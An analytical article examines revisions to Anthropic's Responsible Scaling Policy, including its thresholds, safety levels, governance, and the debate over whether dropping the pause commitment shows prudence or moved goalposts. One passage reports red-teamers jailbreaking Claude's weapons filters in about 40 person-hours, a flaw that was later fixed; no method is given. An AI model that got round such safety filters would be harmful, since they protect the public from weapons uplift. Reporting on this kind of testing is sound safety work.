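# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy revisions as evidence about its trustworthiness

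## What the Responsible Scaling Policy is and how it has been revised

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary public policy for managing catastrophic risks from its AI models. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, issued the first version on 19 September 2023 and had revised it eight times by December 2026. The policy sets out which safeguards the company should have in place for models with dangerous abilities. Because Anthropic can rewrite the policy, people who worry about catastrophic AI risk have studied the revisions for signs of whether the company deserves trust, and they disagree about what the revisions show.

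Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the text in force in December 2026, uses "catastrophic" only for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company's other rules and research cover lesser harms.

### Why Anthropic wrote a policy

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, meaning a company that balances commercial success with public good, as it explained when it announced a new trustee (Anthropic, 2026). According to its public benefit report from the same year, its charter commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run (Anthropic, 2026).

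In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why a company that fears AI would also build it. He argues that a careful developer can lower the risk from everyone's models as well as its own, because rivals copy its safety techniques. They also copy its practices, because they compete with it for staff and customers. He calls this the "Race to the Top". He concedes that a company influences its rivals more when it leads them, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

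A published safety policy suits this theory well because other companies can imitate it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework and that eleven others followed. These frameworks later served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic also describes the RSP as a forcing function within the company, meaning a public target that makes an organisation do safety work it would otherwise postpone. It acknowledges that it needs one because such work takes effort and sometimes sacrifice from several teams, and can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

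### How the original scheme worked

The early versions were based on if-then commitments. If a model had a certain capability, Anthropic had to have specified safeguards in place or delay. In practice, Anthropic would test its models, compare the results with the capabilities named in the policy, add the required safeguards, and pause if those safeguards failed.

Version 1.0 called for a full round of tests whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing, so a threefold gain in each makes a ninefold gain overall. Testers had to draw out the best performance a model could give, because a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look safe. They also had to set the warning threshold low enough that a model would reach it while still needing six times as much effective compute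 to become dangerous.

The company then compared the results with a level of dangerous ability. From version 2.0, Anthropic called these levels capability thresholds and required itself to make a positive case that a model was far enough from them. If it could not rule out the dangerous ability, it had to apply stronger safeguards.

The safeguards come in numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In version 1.0 the term also referred to the class of model that needed the safeguards, as in "an ASL-3 model", but version 2.0 used it only for the safeguards. Each tier has a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard limits what users can get out of a model. For ASL-3, Anthropic's plans of October 2024 described vetting for users who need looser controls, classifiers that screen questions and answers in real time, slower monitoring after the fact, and a rapid response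 to newly found ways round the defences. The security standard protects the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters. The ASL-3 Security Standard requires strong protection against theft by most attackers, but not by the most capable states.

Last came the pause. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, Williams and Freund explain, it had committed to stop developing and deploying them until it could. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the whole policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. (A footnote gave the company some room if reckless competitors pressed ahead, and how much that footnote took back is a matter of dispute.)

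### The numbers do not match

Versions 2.1 and 2.2 use separate numbering for thresholds and safeguards. The two series do not correspond, so readers can easily confuse them.

The number in a capability threshold's name did not always match the ASL number of the safeguards it required. The CBRN-3 threshold (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) covered a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons, and crossing it required ASL-3 safeguards. AI R&D-4, the lower of the two thresholds for AI research, covered a model able to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works entirely remotely. It required the ASL-3 Security Standard, not ASL-4, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The higher thresholds, CBRN-4 for help to state weapons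 programmes and AI R&D-5 for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, called for protections beyond ASL-3 that Anthropic never clearly defined.

The digits are best read as labels within each series. Anthropic wrote in its notes on version 2.1 that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Version 3.0 removed most of the numbering problem by using a single, unnumbered AI research threshold and keeping the term ASL only for protections that already exist.

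### How Anthropic changes the text

Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes, and the board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. The procedure does not require Anthropic to give outsiders advance notice, so a revision can take effect on the day the public first sees it.

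The trust's members hold no Anthropic shares, and their task is to keep the company to its mission. The trust is consulted on the policy's wording but cannot veto it. Its real power is choosing directors, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, describes it as controlling the board. But a pseudonymous analyst, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted seven board seats in early October 2026, of which the trust fills four. One of those four was empty, so the trust had elected only three of the six sitting directors. Shareholders had elected the other three, and the chief executive broke ties. The agreement that governs the trust is not public. Both accounts describe the company before its stock-market listing in November 2026, which Kahn expected to put growing pressure on the arrangement.

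Anthropic dates and describes every version in the changelog, from which the following table condenses the main changes.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Reserves "ASL" for safeguards; introduces capability thresholds, among them one for AI research; replaces fixed tests with a case that a model is far enough from each threshold |
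| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a second CBRN threshold; splits the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Takes sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders out of the ASL-3 Security Standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrites the policy: drops the pause commitment, separates company plans from recommendations to the industry, introduces Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap |
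| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Defines the AI research threshold more closely; states that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers; requires regular briefings for the trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; adjusts the rules for updates on single models |
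| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; guarantees fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, where all regular-clearance staff had been due them; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions |

A revision's version number is a poor guide to its importance. Anthropic called version 2.2 a minor revision that amended a footnote, but it changed which attackers the company had to protect its model weights from. The AI research threshold changed in five of the eight revisions, and Anthropic admitted in the notes to version 3.4 that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

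The changelog is the company's own account of what it did. To check it, an outsider needs a redline, a document that marks every change between two versions. As of May 2026, Anthropic's list of versions included redlines for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, and one for 3.4 came later. It had none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which include the two largest rewrites, so readers have to compare those texts themselves to find exactly what was removed. For 3.0 the company did publish a separate explanation, in which Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as based on more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The main reason, given in the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), is that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace.

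Anthropic's policy page is marked "Last updated Dec 2, 2026", but the current version listed there is still 3.4, in force since July, so the December update did not change the policy. The page also carries news about related documents, and Anthropic had updated it before without changing the RSP, for instance in March 2026, when it posted new rules for staff who report violations.

### Who judges compliance

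Anthropic mostly oversees its own compliance with the policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, approves decisions about models and receives reports of possible violations. Under version 3, the officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a Risk Report, the company's recurring public assessment of danger from its models, is good enough. Staff can report violations anonymously and can go to an executive who does not answer to the officer. The board gets a quarterly summary of these reports.

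Applying the policy depends a good deal on judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, and no outside body had to agree. In the same notice, it wrote that ruling the threshold out had become increasingly difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

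Anthropic has also reported four lapses of its own from its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the specified autonomy tests without amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage may have required an amendment. Some tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. Hardly anyone outside the company could have discovered a three-day delay, so disclosing it is some evidence of candour. But version 2.0, published the same day, lengthened the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Depending on how sympathetic they are to Anthropic, readers will see these changes as fixing bad rules or as bending the rules to fit what the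 company was already doing.

Outside checks on Anthropic exist but are limited. About once a year it commissions a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Outside experts can go further when they get access to a Risk Report, as METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, did in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July 2026 had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Version 3 requires outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances, and Williams and Freund conclude that the company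 "will effectively be grading its own homework" for the time being.

Anthropic lists the RSP among its voluntary commitments. It published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet its statutory duties.

### Three readings and four kinds of trust

Some people see the revisions as prudent, since Anthropic wrote its first policy before anyone knew how to test for these dangers and corrected it as it learned. Others believe the company loosened its promises once they began to constrain it. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change from version 2.2 to 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Still others doubt that the policy ever constrained Anthropic, since the wording always left a way out and the company would probably not have paused anyway.

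A reader can hold parts of more than one view. Williams and Freund, for example, disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably, and they had always thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

Part of the quarrel comes from the word "trustworthy", which covers several things that a revision can affect differently. A company is honest about its plans if what it tells the public matches what it intends and expects. It is reliable if it keeps its promises even when that becomes difficult. A company that openly announces it is dropping a commitment has been honest about it but has still not kept it. When Williams and Freund write that candour about constraints is better than commitments "that won't be followed in practice", they rank honesty above the appearance of reliability.

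Trustworthiness also requires sound judgment, which means choosing safeguards that fit the danger and changing them for good reasons. A company can keep every promise to the letter and still lack this judgment if the promises are badly designed. It must also be able to resist commercial pressure, which depends as much on who inside the company can say no as on anyone's good intentions. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A revision tests that claim most directly when keeping the old wording would have lost the company money or time.

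## The case that the revisions were prudent corrections

The fullest defence of the revisions is Holden Karnofsky's essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), published the day version 3.0 came out. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the writing of version 3.0. He argues that the old policy had design faults, that Anthropic found them by trying to follow it, and that the new version is better. He speaks for himself and not for the company, but he is hardly neutral, since he is defending his own work. A commenter under the essay also pointed out that he stood to become a billionaire by marriage when Anthropic went public.

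Others who favour the change explain it differently. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", and news reports such as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeated that explanation. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, wrote that Anthropic had expected better conditions for policy and coordination than it got. The AI safety researcher known as davidad, who is outside the company, wrote that voluntary slowdowns were a nice idea in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, but that by 2026 racing had become the right move, even for humanity's sake. Bowman endorsed the opening of that statement but did not address the part about racing. Mowshowitz quotes all three in his critique of version 3.0.

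Karnofsky puts less weight on circumstances. He did not think the models of February 2026 posed a high catastrophic risk, and weak regulation did not surprise him. He saw the revision mainly as a way to fix design flaws. This matters for judging the company because if the old policy was badly designed, Anthropic should have changed it even under better circumstances. If the trouble was competition, the policy may have been sound, and Anthropic gave it up because keeping it would have put the company at too great a disadvantage.

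### What the policy was for

Karnofsky had three goals for these policies in 2023. He wanted them to pressure companies to meet their own public standards, which he expected to work because missing them would be embarrassing. He also wanted them to serve as a trial run for regulation, because governments would find it easier to require safeguards that companies already used. And he hoped that testing models against published thresholds would help people agree on how dangerous AI was. None of these goals requires an unbreakable promise, and a voluntary pause was never a core goal for him, though critics dispute what Anthropic led people to believe about pausing.

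There is some reason to think that Karnofsky did not invent these goals afterwards. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that voluntary action by companies was not enough, and that he expected responsible scaling policies to make effective regulation easier. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is one of the revision's harshest critics, also grants that what Karnofsky told him has been consistent over the years. This is evidence about Karnofsky more than about Anthropic, since Habryka was contrasting him with other employees.

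Anthropic gave a similar list of aims when it announced version 3.0. It added that it had recognised from the start that a single company might find some of the later safeguards difficult or impossible, and had hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help.

### What worked, and what half worked

Karnofsky's main success story is about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. The ASL-3 deployment standard required strong resistance to them for certain uses related to weapons. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's researchers prioritized a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers largely because of pressure from this requirement.

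Someone had to invent the filters, and engineers had to build them into the systems that serve Claude to customers and keep them cheap and fast. Others had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. Partners who offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. These people reported to different managers and had other priorities. Karnofsky believes that without a public goal, some would have cared about jailbreaks and others wouldn't, which would have left Claude poorly protected.

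This is an insider's impression, and nobody can test what Anthropic would have done without the policy. The insider is also unsure whether the result was worth the effort. But his account is specific, and a business wouldn't usually put so much work into jailbreak resistance unless something pushed it to.

Habryka doubts that the defences matter much. He estimated that a determined person could jailbreak any model for a particular question in about ten hours, a small fraction of the time needed to build a biological weapon. His example turned out to involve sarin, a chemical weapon, whereas Anthropic's claims at the time covered only biological ones, and he conceded that he might be wrong. A member of the team behind the example then said the team had later got past the biological filters too, with roughly 40 person-hours of work, and had reported the vulnerability, which has since been fixed.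 The policy probably did get Anthropic to build defences it would otherwise have neglected, but it is less clear how much they would hinder a serious attacker.

Karnofsky also sees modest progress towards a shared understanding of risk. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it wrote a public report on how it met the standard. After that, when someone proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often said they would have to explain the change in the next update.

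The policy worked less well for security. It led Anthropic to expand its security work and to limit how fast data can leave its systems, so that a thief could not quickly copy out the large files that hold the model weights. Karnofsky approves of the expansion but worries that its focus drew effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that protect against all sorts of attack.

Staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it meant stopping a sophisticated technical employee with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others thought such insiders were out of scope, and he believes the company probably meets that lower bar even without the limits on outgoing data. On his account, the standard was either out of reach or not very demanding, which supports his claim that the old policy was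 badly designed. The disagreement also means that for some time Anthropic was unsure what one of its central requirements meant.

### Why preparing for ASL-4 backfired

Karnofsky's strongest argument concerns the levels above ASL-3. Anthropic had never spelled them out, but people generally took them to require protecting the weights from state-backed thieves once a model reached the CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 threshold. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would do so within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

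Karnofsky and Anthropic both cite a report on the security of model weights by RAND, an American research institute. RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the institutions most skilled at hacking. RAND concluded that SL5 is "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. This is weaker support than it looks, because Anthropic had never said that ASL-4 required SL5, and a company could fall well short of SL5 and still satisfy a reasonable reading of ASL-4. Karnofsky's point about time is a stronger argument.

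Habryka, a critic of the company, also thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he considers unworkable, although he wants the company held to account for breaking its promises. He says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that they could not hold off state-backed hackers, and that almost all of them dismissed him. If he remembers these conversations correctly, Anthropic was right to drop the security target but should not have set it, since an outsider with what he calls an amateur background in computer security could see the problem.

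Karnofsky says the unreachable target was harmful partly because it stopped working as a forcing function. People lost the urgency they had felt about ASL-3, and they could either gamble on long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

The other effect was on risk assessment. Everyone knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds would oblige Anthropic to slow down or stop, which would hurt the company badly and, as Karnofsky saw it, do little good for the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

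The commenter aysja drew the opposite lesson. She argued that if the prospect of a pause tempted Anthropic to understate danger, people should doubt that it can govern itself, and that removing the pause only removes the consequence of admitting danger. She expected the conflict between safety and commercial success to remain and grow. Karnofsky replied that he was describing psychological pressure, not orders from executives, and that feeling this pressure is no more proof of failed governance than ordinary reluctance to admit a mistake.

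Karnofsky's reply is fair, but it leaves most of the objection unanswered. Version 3.0 does make it easier to write honestly that a model is dangerous, but it doesn't address the other reasons a company might not want to, such as how customers and investors might react. And an outsider who believes him about the pressure has reason to re-examine the assessments Anthropic made while that pressure lasted.

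### Ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial

Karnofsky concludes that public safety targets should be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. A target that is too easy changes nothing, while one that nobody can reach makes people stop trying or argue about whether it applies. He compares this to running five kilometres, where he gets a better time by chasing his personal record than by chasing the world record. A robustly beneficial target is one that should still look like a good use of effort after circumstances change. For example, resistance to jailbreaks on a few topics may turn out to matter less than moderate resistance on many.

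The old policy instead based its targets on what it would take to keep the risk low. Karnofsky had supported that approach. He assumed that companies would object to anything they could not do, and that some goals that looked impossible might become possible. If not, he thought people would "figure something out". He did not expect outsiders to treat the targets as hard commitments that Anthropic could revise only with great difficulty.

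The rule reflects a view that many of Karnofsky's critics reject. He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain" because he thinks burdensome measures with small benefits can pull safety-minded staff away from more important work, tempt people to follow the letter of a rule but not its spirit, and make many people dislike safety policies. He also believes partial improvements are worth having. Someone who expects disaster unless companies become far more careful will see much less value in a list of achievable improvements.

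The rule also makes the policy less informative, because outsiders learn little about whether a target is enough if Anthropic chose it for being achievable. Version 3.0 addresses this with separate recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. One commenter compared this to preaching veganism while eating meat. Karnofsky would answer that no leading AI company was going to pause for long because of such a policy anyway, so admitting it does little harm.

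### No clear line

The original plan assumed that tests would eventually show a model to be dangerous, and that Anthropic would use that result to press governments and other companies to act. Karnofsky no longer believes in a single "risk line". Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its model was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, but passing does not prove that the models would help anyone make a weapon.

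Karnofsky mentions a well-funded randomised trial whose results were still to come, and Anthropic says it supported an extensive laboratory trial, but neither names the trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the most likely candidate six days before Karnofsky's essay, although no public document confirms the link. The non-profit Active Site ran that trial and, in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes it as the largest and longest in-person trial in its field.

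The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a working laboratory to attempt, without instruction, tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

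The trial had nine successes in total, so it could have detected only a very large difference. Other measures favoured AI slightly. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and that group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

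AI helped much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI got over 17% of biology tasks right, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. In a post for METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's researchers recalled that OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

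Karnofsky's description of the evidence is therefore accurate for biology and for the models of 2025. That conclusion is hard to extend, because the trial provides little evidence about experts or later models. Anthropic complains that by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

It doesn't follow that Anthropic needed a looser policy. Under the old one, being unable to rule out that a model was dangerous was enough reason to add safeguards, and Anthropic did so on that basis in May 2025. aysja argued that if nobody can measure the risk, every company is less able to act safely, and that this is a poor reason to remove red lines. Karnofsky's argument is about persuading other people. He thinks a company that stopped work on inconclusive evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm and might find it harder to be taken seriously later.

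### Whose job is political will?

Ambiguous evidence would have mattered less if governments had been eager to act. Karnofsky points out that the first policies of this kind appeared when hopes for regulation were near their peak. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, had recently warned of catastrophe, and a British summit on AI safety and an American executive order soon followed. Anyone who extrapolated from that trend would have expected governments to do far more by early 2026 than they did.

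In that climate, he argues, pausing alone would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its rivals raise money and hire. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could trust the other, because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as a chance to get ahead. He adds that the leader of a race is the most credible person to propose a draw. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and has described some in a private document, but he does not trust himself to write them down as a binding rule.

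The commenter I.M.J. McInnis objected that Anthropic treats political will as something it cannot influence. McInnis wrote that Amodei had often played down the idea of a pause in his essays, and could help create the missing will by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky does not appear to have answered McInnis directly, but he told aysja that he did not consider a race inevitable, and that Anthropic might be able to make one less likely, depending on circumstances. Habryka thought that safety advocates should have pushed for direct limits on AI instead of if-then commitments, and Karnofsky replied that he had seen even less appetite for direct limits.

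Another defender pointed out that Anthropic already supports regulation, funds political groups that favour it, and opposes attempts to block state laws. That answers anyone who says the company does nothing. But McInnis was asking for something else, and a company can back modest laws while its chief executive makes stronger ones sound unrealistic. Defenders are right that political will was weak in early 2026, but this is less convincing as an excuse, because Anthropic is one of the few companies that governments listen to on this subject.

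### How much a living document may change

Anthropic calls the policy a living document. aysja replied that people expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then structure that was the whole point of the policy. Karnofsky disagreed. He wrote that other large projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would have predicted the same for a completely new kind of risk management. He would never have agreed that only the details could change. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is wrong in itself.

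He also spent a year pushing for the change, starting in February 2025, and he offers this as proof that Anthropic cannot revise the policy whenever it likes. He wanted to finish before a model reached the higher thresholds, because a last-minute rewrite would have taught other companies to drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic broke its promises, agrees that announcing the change early was better than announcing it just before a release.

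Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, defends version 3.0 with more regret. He thinks that fixing precise thresholds years ahead is a bad way for a careful developer to set policy. He also predicted that too few people would discuss whether the new policy was a good one. But he felt something like grief for the spirit of version 1.0, and he concedes that its wording, and much of what employees said in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they proved to be. He calls this poor judgment, including on his own part. His case is easier to accept than Karnofsky's because it does not depend on the claim that the public should have expected such a large change.

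### The comparison with existing law

Karnofsky writes that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. One commenter asked whether the European Union's Code of Practice for AI does exactly that. Measure 4.2 of the code allows a company to continue developing or selling a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The commenter added that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to have safety frameworks and follow them, and asked what kind of law would have kept Anthropic from dropping its commitments. Karnofsky does not appear to have replied.

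The commenter could have said that these rules leave companies to judge their own risk. As he describes it, the code requires acceptable risk, but a developer uses its own framework to decide what is acceptable, rather than a regulator specifying which safeguards a model needs. This also creates a problem for his side of the argument, because where the law makes a company follow its own framework, the company can loosen its legal duty by loosening the framework. Anthropic meets these requirements partly through its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so the effect of version 3.0 on its legal duties depends on what that document contains.

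Mowshowitz also sees a tension with the testbed goal. He argues that if governments find it easiest to require what companies have already committed to, a company that stops making commitments gives them less to require. But Karnofsky's claim was about practices that companies already carry out, and he expects lawmakers to learn more from safeguards in daily use than from promises about future ones. The ASL-3 filters are in daily use, and some other companies have since adopted similar ones. Nobody had built the ASL-4 defences, so on Karnofsky's view, removing them from Anthropic's own plan took away nothing that a government could have copied.

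## The case that the revisions moved the goalposts

Karnofsky asks people to judge each revision by whether the new text is better than the old. Critics answer that the policy was a promise as well as a plan, and that other people had acted on it. They say people who feared a catastrophe took jobs at Anthropic, supported it or stopped objecting to it partly because it had promised to hold back if its safeguards fell behind. They argue that Anthropic then loosened the promise when keeping it was about to become expensive, so outsiders should give its newer promises less weight.

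Oliver Habryka and Zvi Mowshowitz have made this case at greatest length. The LessWrong writer aysja, the journalist Garrison Lovely, Ruben Bloom (who has worked with Habryka on LessWrong) and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, have argued parts of it. Most of them belong to the same small community, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent reports would be.

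### Who relied on the promise

aysja called the change the breaking of a meaningful promise, on which many people had based career decisions. Ó hÉigeartaigh was more specific, in questions that Mowshowitz reprints. He thought Anthropic and its staff had presented the commitments as firmer than they were. They had used them to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures at a time when governments were more open to strict regulation. He also found it plausible, though he could not confirm it, that the commitments had helped the company raise money from safety-conscious investors.

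Part of this is on the public record. Anyone can read the old policies, and some employees defended them in public. In 2023, for example, the researcher Evan Hubinger rebuked a critic for saying that the policy left the conditions for a pause unclear. Much of the rest comes from private conversations, for which outsiders have only the word of the people who report them. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Bloom says employees cited the company's commitments to him when they justified working for a company in the AI race.

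Habryka also described how the promise may have misled people about strategy. When someone told him that America had to beat China to powerful AI, he would object that China could steal the model weights. The other person would answer that Anthropic had committed to preventing such theft, so preventing it must be possible. He thinks some of these people would have chosen a different strategy if they had known how hard that was. A commenter who had discussed top-level security with funders and policy researchers replied that none of them had mentioned Anthropic's policy. Habryka answered that he meant safety researchers and leaders in effective altruism, a charitable movement that funds much AI safety work, not security specialists.

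In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky guessed that there was at least some truth in claims that people had relied on Anthropic's promises. But he was surprised to have seen so few specifics about who promised what, and who made important plans because of it. He had mostly seen people quote Hubinger, who says they misread him, and he could not recall encountering anything like that in his year or so at the company. Neither aysja nor Ó hÉigeartaigh named anyone who took a job because of the pause commitment.

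Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who regrets how firm the early commitments sounded, partly filled this gap in his reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh. He wrote that the policy had "definitely played some role" in recruitment, though a smaller one than talk of not pushing the frontier of AI. He expected that employees had used the policy to dismiss critics, but thought Hubinger's comment was a bad example of this. He disputed the point about regulation, which the commitments were meant to encourage, and thought that trying them voluntarily had at least kept a flawed idea from becoming law. He declined to discuss fundraising, except to note that one early investment round came well before the policy.

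Thomas works for the company and has good reason to play this down, so his answer is the best evidence that the policy attracted people to the company. It doesn't show how many, or whether they would have joined anyway.

He also disclosed that staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. In version 2.2, published that May, Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment. So for about a year, employees could know that the central promise might be dropped, but applicants and outside supporters could not. Discussing the change did not mean Anthropic had decided on it, and Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved it only "very recently" before its release. Still, anyone who relied on the old wording in 2025 has a stronger complaint than someone who relied on it in 2023, because nobody has shown that there was a plan to drop it then.

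### Did the promise loosen because it became costly?

The critics' main evidence is Version 3.0. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient, and critics often cite its narrowing of the security standard in May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4.

Mowshowitz puts particular weight on how the exceptions changed. Under version 2, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the American government to regulate. Mowshowitz reads this as an exception for emergencies only. Under version 3.0, he argues, Anthropic is willing to reach the thresholds first, even where the risk it adds is not small. Ó hÉigeartaigh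 objected that people want commitments precisely so that they can rely on them when conditions are bad.

One commenter under Karnofsky's essay compared the pause commitment to nuclear deterrence. A threat to retaliate prevents an attack only if the other side believes it, even though retaliating after an attack would do no good. By the same logic, a believable promise to pause might have kept the race from getting so bad, and it makes little sense to drop the promise because the race is bad. But retaliation hurts the attacker, whereas a pause at Anthropic would have left more customers for its rivals, so it is hard to see what they had to fear.

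The timing fits both the critics' account and Karnofsky's. A company looking for a way out of a requirement and a company discovering that the requirement is badly designed would both tend to act when it is near, because that is when staff start trying to meet it. The commitment Anthropic kept doesn't settle the question either. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still promises at least ASL-3 protections for models past its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do, but it was already running those protections. Critics can say that Anthropic kept a promise it had already done the work to meet, while Karnofsky can say that it kept the one that proved achievable.

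A revision that hurt Anthropic's interests would have been better evidence of good faith. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post had expected the company to issue a public warning at about this point. It could have announced that its commitments would soon take effect, that no company could tell whether its models were dangerous, and that governments or the leading developers should therefore agree on limits. The commenter thought it made no sense to expect a consensus about risk before Anthropic had made such a public sacrifice. Another replied that any agreement would have to include Elon Musk's company xAI, which was only months behind and did not routinely test its models for dangerous abilities, or else be directed against it. That is a good reason to doubt that the plan would have worked, but even a failed appeal would have given outsiders some evidence against the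 suspicion that Anthropic was protecting its business.

### The earlier dispute over the capability frontier

The dispute over the RSP follows an older one. In Anthropic's first years, many people concerned about safety believed the company had promised not to advance the frontier (the most capable AI models anyone has built), so as not to speed up the race between developers.

The best-known evidence concerns Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Amodei gave him the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern similarly understood from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only second-best ones. The post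 concedes that this was never a hard public commitment.

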